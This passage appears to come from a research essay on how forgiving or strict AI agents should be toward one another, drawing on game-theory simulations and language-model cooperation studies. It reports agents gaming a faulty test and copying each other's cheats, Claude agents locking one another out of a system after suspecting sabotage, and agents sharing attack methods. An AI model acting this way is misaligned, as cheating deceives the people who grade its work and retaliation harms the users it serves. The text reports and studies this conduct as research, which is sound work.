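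Without messages, an all-deceptive population resisted newcomers in 26% of the resampled versions, and an all-neutral one did so in 86%. Some versions therefore had two or more lasting outcomes, and the starting mix decided which one occurred. When agents could send each other messages, selection drove out deceptive agents, and benevolence was the most likely outcome. Neutral agents also became more forgiving, cooperating after mutual defection 22% of the time instead of 9%, apparently because a message could show that a defection had been an accident.

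In a four-player public goods game, messages helped deceivers instead. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 a round to their 1.38 with messages, and 3.76 to their 2.14 without them. When the researchers reversed the roles, a single benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79 to their 3.32. Swapping residents and newcomers in this way is close to changing which strategy arrived first, but the researchers recorded only the payoffs in each group and did not follow the population to see which strategy took over. For the two-player game, they calculated results for different mixes of strategies but did not vary the order in which the strategies entered.

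In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models write programs that receive their opponent's source code before choosing a move. To test whether models can understand such code, the researchers showed them 239 existing strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly in 88% of cases, and in 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. In the games, agents told to deceive when useful did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

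If agents can read each other's code, forgiving agents could need a smaller share of the population to spread among defectors, because they could recognise a defector without being exploited first. Suppose that a program cooperates throughout a match with partners it judges cooperative and defects against the rest, but misjudges 12% of cooperative partners and 12% of defectors. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it would need to make up about 8% of the population to spread among defectors, compared with 25% for generous tit-for-tat. With perfect judgement, two such programs would be enough. The study's evolutionary runs began with cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents together, so they didn't test whether it matters which kind comes first.

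### A direct test of order

The missing experiment would introduce the same strategies in different orders and at different shares of the population. It needs a population of defectors, a strict strategy and a forgiving one. The researchers should choose the strategies by measuring how often each program cooperates after a defection (q), because strict and forgiving programs can both be labelled "cooperative". Before the first run, they should also define what counts as strict, for example a q of at most 0.1, and measure all the payoffs between the programs to calculate each invasion barrier.

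In the three main conditions, strict strategies enter first, forgiving strategies enter first, or both enter together. Every condition uses the same number of each kind of newcomer, and they replace randomly chosen members. When the two groups enter separately, the gap must be long enough for the first to spread or die out. No other strategies enter, because with a steady supply of random newcomers, entry order would only delay the outcome instead of making a lasting difference.

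The donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 1% noise gives definite predictions. Suppose that tit-for-tat and a forgiving strategy with q = 1/3 enter a population of 10,000 defectors, with a gap of 200 generations if they arrive separately, and that agents copy each other with an intensity of selection of 1. The barriers are about 1% for tit-for-tat and 26% for the forgiving strategy, so entry shares of 5% and 40% fall on different sides of the higher one:

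| Order of entry | Each group enters with 5% | Each group enters with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict first | forgiving strategy wins, 1.94 a round | forgiving strategy wins, 1.94 a round |
| Forgiving first | tit-for-tat wins, 1.00 a round | forgiving strategy wins, 1.94 a round |
| Together | forgiving strategy wins, 1.94 a round | forgiving strategy wins, 1.94 a round |

Order changes the lasting outcome in only one of the six cases. If a small forgiving group arrives first, it dies out within several dozen generations. Tit-for-tat then replaces the defectors, but by then no forgiving agents are left to tolerate its mistakes. The population ends up with about half the payoff it could have had, even though both strategies entered it.

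When the small forgiving and tit-for-tat groups arrive together, the forgiving group shrinks from 5% of the population to about 1% before tit-for-tat has displaced enough defectors for it to recover. That leaves roughly 100 forgiving agents out of 10,000, but it would leave only about ten in a population of 1,000, and chance could easily eliminate them. The 12-agent populations used so far are far too small to test this.

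Two control conditions would help separate whether the order of entry matters from whether strict agents are necessary at all. In the first, only the forgiving group enters. It should fail at 5% and succeed at 40%, which would show that strict agents are necessary only below the barrier. In the second, only the strict group enters, to show how much cooperation is possible without forgiveness. Further runs could shorten the gap between arrivals or spread a 40% entry over many small steps. Testing small steps matters for AI agents because a developer can switch all its customers to a new model at once or move them gradually, and a gradual release might keep a forgiving strategy below its barrier the whole time.

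Researchers could start with the programs that Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar have already published. They would need to test constant defectors as well as model-written aggressive programs, because some of the aggressive programs cooperate so often that they hardly present a barrier. Agents that choose each move afresh, or pass advice to their successors, would need a separate experiment because their strategies could change between arrivals.

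## Language-model agents that pass strategies and habits to others

A language-model agent can pick up another agent's behaviour without retraining, by reading that agent's advice, running on a rewritten copy of its instructions, or looking through its past work. The first agents could therefore influence later ones long after developers have withdrawn the first agents. Whether they do depends on what later agents can see and on how the underlying model changes what it passes on.

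### Ten generations of advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let agents advise their successors in a donation game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs. The donor chooses how much of its resources to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner again, so they can only reward each other indirectly. Before deciding, a donor sees what the recipient gave its last partner, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

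After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, adapt those strategies into their own, and join the next game. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models from 2024. All agents in a run used the same model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations on average, which in this game means they gave more. GPT-4o agents grew poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable trend, and several of their runs improved and then declined sharply. In the best run of each model, the average donation rose by 4.35% a generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

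Claude's success also varied between runs. In the two runs that failed, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may inevitably end in mutual defection if its initial cooperation falls below some threshold. That would be history dependence, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if the first generation's generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting levels by chance one time in ten. The researchers also didn't set the starting level, so something else about those first strategies may have mattered more.

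A strict stage doesn't seem to have come first. Vallinder and Hughes print one randomly chosen Claude strategy from the first generation and one from the tenth. The early agent opens by giving 40%, then gives the average of the last three donations in the chain it can see. The late agent opens with 62%, puts most of the weight on the recipient's own last donation and adds a bonus, but cuts its donation steeply if the recipient gave less than 24%. Suppose that everyone else in the chain gave 60%. Leaving out some small adjustments, the two rules then give:

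| The recipient's last donation | First-generation agent gives | Tenth-generation agent gives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Nothing | 40% | 25% |

The penalty for giving nothing grew from 20 percentage points to 54, and the reward for generosity also grew. If these two agents are typical, agents became stricter towards free riders and more generous towards givers at the same time.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects to the design because the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, and self-interested players who know this have no reason to give. Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell the agents how many rounds there were, which blocks that reasoning. But the objection raises the possibility that some models give out of habit. In a donation game with no fixed end, where agents couldn't learn how their partners had treated others, GPT-4o mini still cooperated 36% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1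 never did. A generous first generation may therefore reflect the model more than any norm its agents have worked out.

Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version with costly punishment, in which a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer on average, Gemini populations became much poorer, and GPT-4o populations changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and each unit they spent removed three from the population, one from the punisher and two from the recipient.

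Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times across all five runs. So few punishments can hardly have made them richer directly. The threat of punishment may have made them more generous, since the prompt included a warning that others could punish them. These five runs may also have gone better by luck.

### Selection or rewriting

Claude's growing generosity could have come from selection, if generous agents earned more and so passed on their advice, or from rewriting, if Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when asked to modify it. Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations, and newcomers were often more generous than the survivors who advised them. GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous than their advisers.

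*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes, although its agents did arithmetic and never interacted with each other. Each market held 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their instructions. Agents earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for every token (piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how the market paid.

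In a third condition, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Any change there came from rewriting and chance. These are the averages over ten runs of 25 rounds:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
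| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Without selection, accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market that fined mistakes. That rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it shows how easily a researcher could mistake the rewriting model's effect for an effect of selection. Selection clearly contributed, since accuracy ended significantly higher with fines than without selection. In the token market, selection had to overcome a tendency in the opposite direction.

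Vallinder and Hughes's experiment needs the same control. If Claude's donations also rose when randomly chosen agents survived and gave advice, the success of the first agents' strategies would explain little of the increase.

The token market also shows how much influence one early agent can have. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from one founder, which never happened without selection. Bankruptcies may explain this. They continued throughout because the average agent lost about 209 units in the first round and still lost about 60 in the last. With fines for mistakes, an agent that reached 94% accuracy gained about 70 units a round and was fairly safe, so the descendants of several founders could survive.

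An agent descended from a founder may not behave like it, because a model rewrote the instructions at every step. By the end, instructions in the token market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The market paid the same for right and wrong answers, so it never favoured wrong ones directly. But it charged for text, and agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Reciprocity could weaken in the same way. If checking a partner's record takes tokens, a market that charges for them may favour agents that stop checking, even if nobody intended it to.

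### Punishment with and without a stated price

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied costly punishment in the diner's dilemma. Agents in a group of four agree to split the bill, and each then orders a budget or a premium meal. Ordering the premium meal counts as defection, because the others pay for most of it. The society had eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, and each followed one of four strategies:

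- **Easy-going cooperators** always order the budget meal and never punish.
- **Cooperator-punishers** order the budget meal and punish defectors.
- **Moralists** do the same, but also punish agents who fail to punish.
- **Reluctant cooperators** order the premium meal until someone punishes them, then cooperate.

After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of a random other agent, with a higher probability if it had earned more. The researchers tried two starting mixes. For each, they either left the costs of punishment for the model to judge or stated that the punished agent lost three or six times as much as the punisher. These strategies were the most common after ten meals:

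| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Costs not stated | Loss of 3 for each 1 spent | Loss of 6 for each 1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | reluctant cooperators | cooperator-punishers and moralists | moralists |
| 3 of 8 | reluctant cooperators | moralists | cooperator-punishers and moralists |

Whether reluctant cooperators took over depended on the stated costs, not the starting mix. When the model had to judge the costs itself, it apparently made the punishments too mild to outweigh the gain from a premium meal. In the first mix, reluctant cooperators had taken over by the second meal. An instruction to punish defectors may therefore achieve little unless it also specifies how heavy the punishment should be.

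The researchers ran each condition only once and call the results preliminary. Moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once nobody defects, so chance decides which of them becomes more common. The agents accurately followed strategies they were assigned, so the study doesn't show that models would start punishing unprompted. Punishers were present from the first meal in every run, so it also doesn't show whether they could have entered later. Vallinder and Hughes found that Gemini agents overused punishment even though they knew what they lost by punishing, so telling agents about that loss isn't always enough to prevent overuse.

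### How long a starting norm lasts

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues varied the norms that agents started with. The agents fished from a shared lake, could punish each other at some loss to themselves, saw how well some others were doing and voted on a common rule every round. Each agent began with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The researchers compared altruistic, selfish and mixed societies for seven models and recorded how long each society lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

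When fish reproduced quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the starting norm for 2%. When fish reproduced slowly, the figures were 6% and 2%, and differences in how the starting norm affected each model accounted for another 11%. In that setting, larger models lasted longer when they started with an altruistic norm, while smaller ones collapsed early whatever their norm. Two developers who use different models could therefore give their agents the same starting norm and get different results.

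Learning from successful peers didn't reliably help. Selfish societies sometimes lasted longer when agents could vote on a rule but couldn't see who was doing well, perhaps because agents who could see this copied whoever had just taken the most fish.

In a version with simple rule-following agents, Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after 15 rounds, and cooperation soon collapsed, so early enforcement had left no lasting habit. In the reputation studies, populations kept cooperating after shunning disappeared, but those agents still followed a tolerant norm under which they withheld help from defectors, whereas Gupta and colleagues' agents had nothing else to limit overfishing once punishment ended.

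Some habits do last without enforcement. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language-model agents earned points by choosing the same name as their partner. Once a whole population used one name, it normally kept using it. To overturn this convention, the researchers added agents that always used another name. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the name. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned one weak convention without any added agents.

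Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured this share in simulations of 10,000 agents that used response patterns from four models. When any agent could meet any other, the share needed to overturn a population's preferred name was typically 17% with GPT-4o and 44% with QwQ-32B. The share needed was often smaller on networks. On the network with the most uneven connections, it was typically 16% for randomly placed agents and 3% for agents in the best-connected positions.

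These shares resemble invasion barriers, except that the added agents never change their behavior, however badly they do. A common name is also much easier to preserve than cooperation, because an agent that abandons the name loses points at once, whereas an agent that stops cooperating gains until the others respond.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

The most direct evidence on whether enforcement stops a bad habit from spreading comes from experiments on cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running on gpt-5.6-luna.

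When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

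In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, so the habit could start without a bad first agent. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

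Rejection reduced copying but didn't stop it:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |
| No other agent's work | 7% |

The figures come from three experiments, and only the top two can be strictly compared. Still, a third of the agents who saw a cheat cheated anyway, although the reviewer had caught nearly every one. When the automatic test labeled the cheats instead of a reviewer, most agents copied a cheat even if the test had rejected it.

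Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but they were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no label and 82% if it labeled the cheat as accepted. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. However, the experiment varied whether the cheat had been accepted, not which message came first, since agents saw the warning and the label together.

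The habit lasted only under some conditions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating could persist and sometimes grow along a chain of agents after the first cheater had left, although honest successes tended to reduce it.

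### Why rejecting a cheat differs from refusing a defector

In models of reciprocity, early enforcement stops defection from spreading because it lowers defectors' earnings, and agents copy high earners. Vaid's agents read a record instead of comparing earnings. The record still showed the cheat after it was rejected, next to honest solutions that had all failed the same test. For such agents, enforcement has to change what they see as well as what a cheater earns. Vallinder and Hughes's newcomers avoided this problem because they read advice only from the richer half, so the losing strategies disappeared. Vaid leaves to future research whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

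The results don't show that defection would spread in the same way, because cheating on a task differs from defecting against a partner. A defector takes a benefit from a partner, who can refuse to help next time. An agent that cheats on a task deceives whoever set or graded it, and the other agents on its team may lose nothing. In that case they have no defection to retaliate against, so tit-for-tat would not punish the cheater. Even if they refused to work with it, its code would still pass the test.

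The rewards also depend on other agents in different ways. Defection soon stops being advantageous among tit-for-tat players, but a cheat that fools the test earns the same reward however many other agents are honest, so only a better test or an outside penalty can make it unprofitable.

Agents also need a method to cheat, and a visible example can give them one. Showing lone agents a working cheat, with no author or label, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Every agent already knows how to refuse help, so seeing a defector doesn't teach it a new method. It might still learn that others tolerate defection, and the effect of the word "accepted" in Vaid's experiments makes this a serious possibility. Researchers could test it by showing agents a record in which a defector exploits one partner and the next three refuse to help it. If those agents defected more than agents that had seen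 only cooperation, early enforcement would be spreading some of the defection it punishes.

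## Norms for the first AI agents deployed

In the simulations, strict strategies had to come first because most of the population defected. If the first AI agents deal mainly with partners that already return cooperation, there is much less reason to start with strict strategies. Researchers can check whether current models return cooperation by measuring their p and q.

### How strict current models are

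In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured both rates for 25 models from seven developers. The models played ten cooperation games, including four prisoner's dilemmas, against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other. Most matches had a known length of ten rounds.

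| Model | Cooperates after cooperation (p) | Cooperates after defection (q) | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 9% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 18% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34% | 2% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 23% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% | −0.08 |

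Nearly all the models that rewarded cooperation were strict. All 25 forgave fewer than a quarter of defections, so generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 would be more forgiving than any of them. Some models were exploitable. With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner of DeepSeek R1 earns more by defecting, because R1 doesn't reward cooperation enough. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so its partners would have no reason to cooperate.

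The rates for the most capable models are rough because Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for them. Opus 4.6's 4.5%, for example, comes from about eight forgiving moves out of 179. Knowing when the game would end also lowered p for some models. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round, and leaving that round out would raise its p from 78% to roughly 87%. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds.

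Newer models were not reliably more cooperative. Among OpenAI's models, the overall cooperation rate was 50% for GPT-4o mini, 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 48% for GPT-5.4. Among Google's, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A business that upgrades its agents may therefore change their strategy without meaning to.

The experimental set-up matters too. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and explain every move. The three models' overall cooperation rates were between 52% and 57%, much closer together than Affonso's. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. In the last round with a generous partner, however, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while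 Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number changed how much five commercial models cooperated, even though it leaves the game's incentives unchanged. When no penalty in the game exceeded 1, all five cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger stakes, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when called cooperative. The size of these effects also varied with the language of the prompt, though the Arabic and Chinese prompts also worded the goal differently.

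*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found other weaknesses in small open-weight models. Models trained mainly to follow instructions were slow to retaliate, so partners could exploit them. Reasoning models tended to favour short-term gains, but several reciprocated more after a one-sentence reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. Developers therefore need to test their agents with the prompts they will run on.

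### Would the first agents meet mostly defectors?

Suppose that a new agent deals equally often with each of Affonso's 25 models, that every model sticks to its measured p and q, and that matches are very long. With b = 3 and c = 1, the newcomer's average payoff depends on its strategy as follows:

| Newcomer's strategy | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.22 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.34 |
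| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Always cooperate | 0.71 |

This is almost the reverse of what happens among defectors. Cooperating earns more than defecting because the average p − q of these models is about 0.50, well above the threshold of one third. Tit-for-tat does poorly because it retaliates every time, and even the most cooperative models sometimes defect after cooperation. The calculation exaggerates that problem because ten-round matches give retaliation less time to build up and some of the measured defections were planned for a known last round. Still, always cooperating would earn more than always defecting until constant defectors replaced about a third of these partners.

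No real market contains equal numbers of 25 models. Eight of the 25 had a p − q below one third, and seven of those eight came from the group of mostly cheaper models. If most businesses in a market run the cheapest agents available, that market could look much more like the simulations.

In the CoopEval experiments, models also almost always defected when they met once and had no way to respond to defection. The assumption of a defecting population therefore fits anonymous, one-off deals fairly well, but strict and forgiving reciprocity are equally useless there because no second round follows. The assumption fits repeated dealings between capable models badly, and that is where the choice between strict and forgiving reciprocity matters.

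### Four policies

A developer unsure who its agents will meet could release strict agents and make them more forgiving later. This works best for a small developer in a hostile market, because strict agents lose almost nothing to defectors. The main objection is that the second step may never happen. In the 1992 simulation, selection brought in forgiveness automatically, but a developer has to decide to relax its agents and may misread the evidence. If two strict agents fall into retaliation after a mistake, their logs fill with defections. The developer may then conclude that the market is hostile, even though the agents' own strictness caused most of those defections.

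A developer whose market share is above the invasion barrier could skip the strict stage and make its agents forgiving from the start. But few developers control a quarter of a market, and a policy that relies on one has drawbacks. If the developer overestimates its share or releases the agents too gradually, defectors will benefit from exploiting the forgiving agents, and the developer's customers will bear the losses.

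Agents could also punish unprovoked defection but quickly repair mistakes, as contrite tit-for-tat does. This strategy has a very low barrier and achieves nearly full cooperation, and it doesn't need to be relaxed later. The main objection is that it fails when partners disagree about who defected first, as agents from different companies with separate logs sometimes will.

The remaining option is to keep agents forgiving and let a platform deal with defectors. Verified identities stop a defector from returning under a new name, and shared records let agents recognise it before it has exploited them. Suppose that records identify three quarters of constant defectors in advance, without falsely accusing anyone, and that forgiving agents never help those defectors. Agents with q = 1/3 then need a share of about 4.5% to spread, rather than 25%. Governments have begun to consider controls for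 agents that work across companies. For example, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote a framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, for the Australian government.

The main objection to relying on a platform is that a wrong record follows an agent everywhere. An experiment by de Melo and colleagues suggests how much damage this could do. They told models that a partner was cooperative or competitive, but the label was unrelated to how the partner then played. The models cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners labelled cooperative and 42% with partners labelled competitive, even though they had 20 rounds to observe the partner's actual behaviour. A platform that controls such labels also has a great deal of power over who can do business.

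### A developer with 5% or 30% of the market

Suppose that every agent from other developers always defects, that agents meet at random and that mistakes are very rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer's strategy | 5% share: its agents | 5% share: defectors | 30% share: its agents | 30% share: defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
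| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

With 5% of the market, generous agents lose money for their users and would soon disappear. With 30%, they earn more than tit-for-tat agents would, but their lead over the defectors is only 0.07, compared with 0.30 for tit-for-tat. They would therefore spread more slowly at first, and a small error in the estimated market share could reverse the result. Contrite agents do best in both cases.

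The smaller developer can choose a q between 0 and 1/3. If mistakes occur in 1% of rounds, agents that forgive 8% of defections can spread from 5% of the population. They earn about 1.78 a round when they play each other, while tit-for-tat agents earn 1.00. The six Claude models that Affonso tested were already close to this compromise, forgiving between 4% and 9% of defections, but they returned cooperation less reliably than the calculation assumes.

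Common mistakes change the picture a good deal:

| Strategy | Share needed, 1% mistakes | Share needed, 10% mistakes | Payoff among its own kind, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1% | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.5% | 7% | 1.67 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 26% | 38% | 1.54 |

When 10% of moves go wrong, q = 1/3 becomes too high for a developer with 30% of the market, which would have to reduce it to about 1/4. The developer with 5% can't establish any of the three strategies. Mistakes thus make forgiveness more useful among cooperators but harder to introduce among defectors. For a small developer, making its agents more accurate or their moves easier for partners to interpret may do more for cooperation than changing q in any way.

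Choosing partners helps the small developer most. Suppose again that mistakes are rare and q = 1/3. Suppose also that two forgiving agents stay together for 100 rounds on average, that any relationship involving a defector ends after ten, and that finding a new partner takes no time. Forgiving agents with only 5% of the market then spend about 28% of their rounds with each other, because those relationships last longer. They average 0.28 a round and the defectors 0.05. Without partner choice, the same forgiving agents lost 0.22 a round.

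All of this assumes that everyone else defects. If the rest of the market consisted of Affonso's 25 models in equal numbers, the 5% developer would earn about 0.70 a round with forgiving agents and 0.37 with tit-for-tat. So the developer should find out which strategies its agents will meet before it chooses a norm.

### What developers and researchers publish

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution that contains some direct guidance on other agents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes between principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, and everyone else. An AI agent that negotiates for another person is not a principal. Under the constitution, Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the agent is courteous in return, but Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions and can treat it with suspicion if it is clearly adversarial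 or means harm. In general, Claude should apply the same values and judgement to AI systems as it does to humans in the same role, so it should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

This is a form of reciprocity that starts out cooperative and is lenient in doubtful cases, since an agent becomes suspicious only once the other agent's bad intent is clear. But the passage doesn't cover how long suspicion should last or how an agent can regain trust, and strict and forgiving strategies differ most on these points. Askell and colleagues write that they will probably provide more detailed guidance on work with multiple AI models.

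The emphasis on honesty also limits how Claude can retaliate. A purchasing agent that followed this guidance could stop doing favours for a supplier that had let it down, but it couldn't lie to the supplier. Both responses count as defection in game theory, though most people would consider the second much worse.

In Affonso's games, Claude models were stricter than this guidance might suggest. After a partner defected, they defected in the next round more than nine times out of ten. But the games gave the moves neutral labels such as J and F, so a model may not treat a defection as strong evidence of bad intent.

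Anthropic has also published experiments on groups of its agents in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals, such as most trading partners. It also thinks that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes agents' interactions go well.

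### When to relax, and who decides

A developer could look for two signals that its agents can safely forgive more. The first is p − q, how much more often partners cooperate after its agents cooperate than after they defect. If this difference is clearly above c/b, cooperating more will raise the agents' payoffs. The developer can estimate the difference from its logs, where its agents' own mistakes provide some of the defections needed for the comparison.

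The other signal is how a partner behaves after an agent forgives it. A partner that defected by mistake will usually cooperate again, while an exploiter will keep defecting. The developer could give a random 2% of its agents a higher q and compare their earnings with those of the rest. This trial can show whether a few forgiving agents do well, but not whether the market would stay safe if all agents forgave as much, because exploiters have more to gain when forgiveness is common. It therefore makes sense to raise q in small steps, stay well below the limit of 1 − c/b and repeat the trial at each step.

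A high rate of cooperation is, by itself, weak evidence that an agent will keep cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through round 9 but in none in round 10. Developers should therefore check separately how a partner behaves in the last weeks of a contract and when retaliation poses little threat to it. The results stop being reliable when the partner's developer releases a new model, because cooperation has changed so much between versions.

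It is less clear who should decide how forgiving an agent should be. Under Anthropic's constitution, businesses that deploy Claude can adjust its default behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can adjust it further within limits set by the business. All three could have some say, and their interests differ. When an agent forgives a defector, its user bears the loss, while much of the benefit from a more cooperative market goes to other people. If users decide separately, they may choose less forgiveness than would be good for them as a group. But a developer that imposes more forgiveness is making its users bear losses for a public good, and it should at least tell them.

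Agents could also relax their own norms as they learn about a market. This would be faster, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the general principle that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. An agent that gradually changed how it treated partners without anyone's approval would fit badly with that principle. A reasonable compromise is for people to set the range of q and let the agent choose within it.

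### Harms that the payoffs leave out

In the models, the player that defects also suffers the retaliation, but when AI agents retaliate, the consequences fall on the people they work for. Suppose two businesses use tit-for-tat agents that deal with each other weekly, and each agent makes a mistake in 1% of its moves. After one mistake, the agents take turns defecting until the next one, which is about a year away on average. During that time, both businesses receive worse service because of an error that neither owner made or perhaps even noticed.

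Agents can also retaliate when nobody has defected. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's experiments, describes a test in which three agents ran on the same Claude model. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. When their work kept disappearing, the agents assumed sabotage. They shut down each other's programs and, in the most serious cases, locked each other out of the system.

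Contrite tit-for-tat wouldn't have prevented this conflict, because every agent could sincerely regard itself as the victim. In 98% of the runs with the Mythos 5 model, the agents eventually agreed a truce by communicating. They apologised, explained the conflict and asked humans to step in. A useful norm for early agents might therefore be to ask a partner for an explanation before retaliating. Asking takes little effort compared with a long feud, although a dishonest partner could use the delay to defect again.

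The payoffs also leave out the effects on anyone outside the game. Two sales agents that cooperate by keeping prices high profit at their customers' expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a more serious case, in which a group of agents shared methods of attack on a message board. It notes that there is currently no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group. A norm of rewarding cooperative partners needs an exception for partners that want help with something harmful, even though every model of the donation game would count refusing them as defection.

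### When people are in the group too

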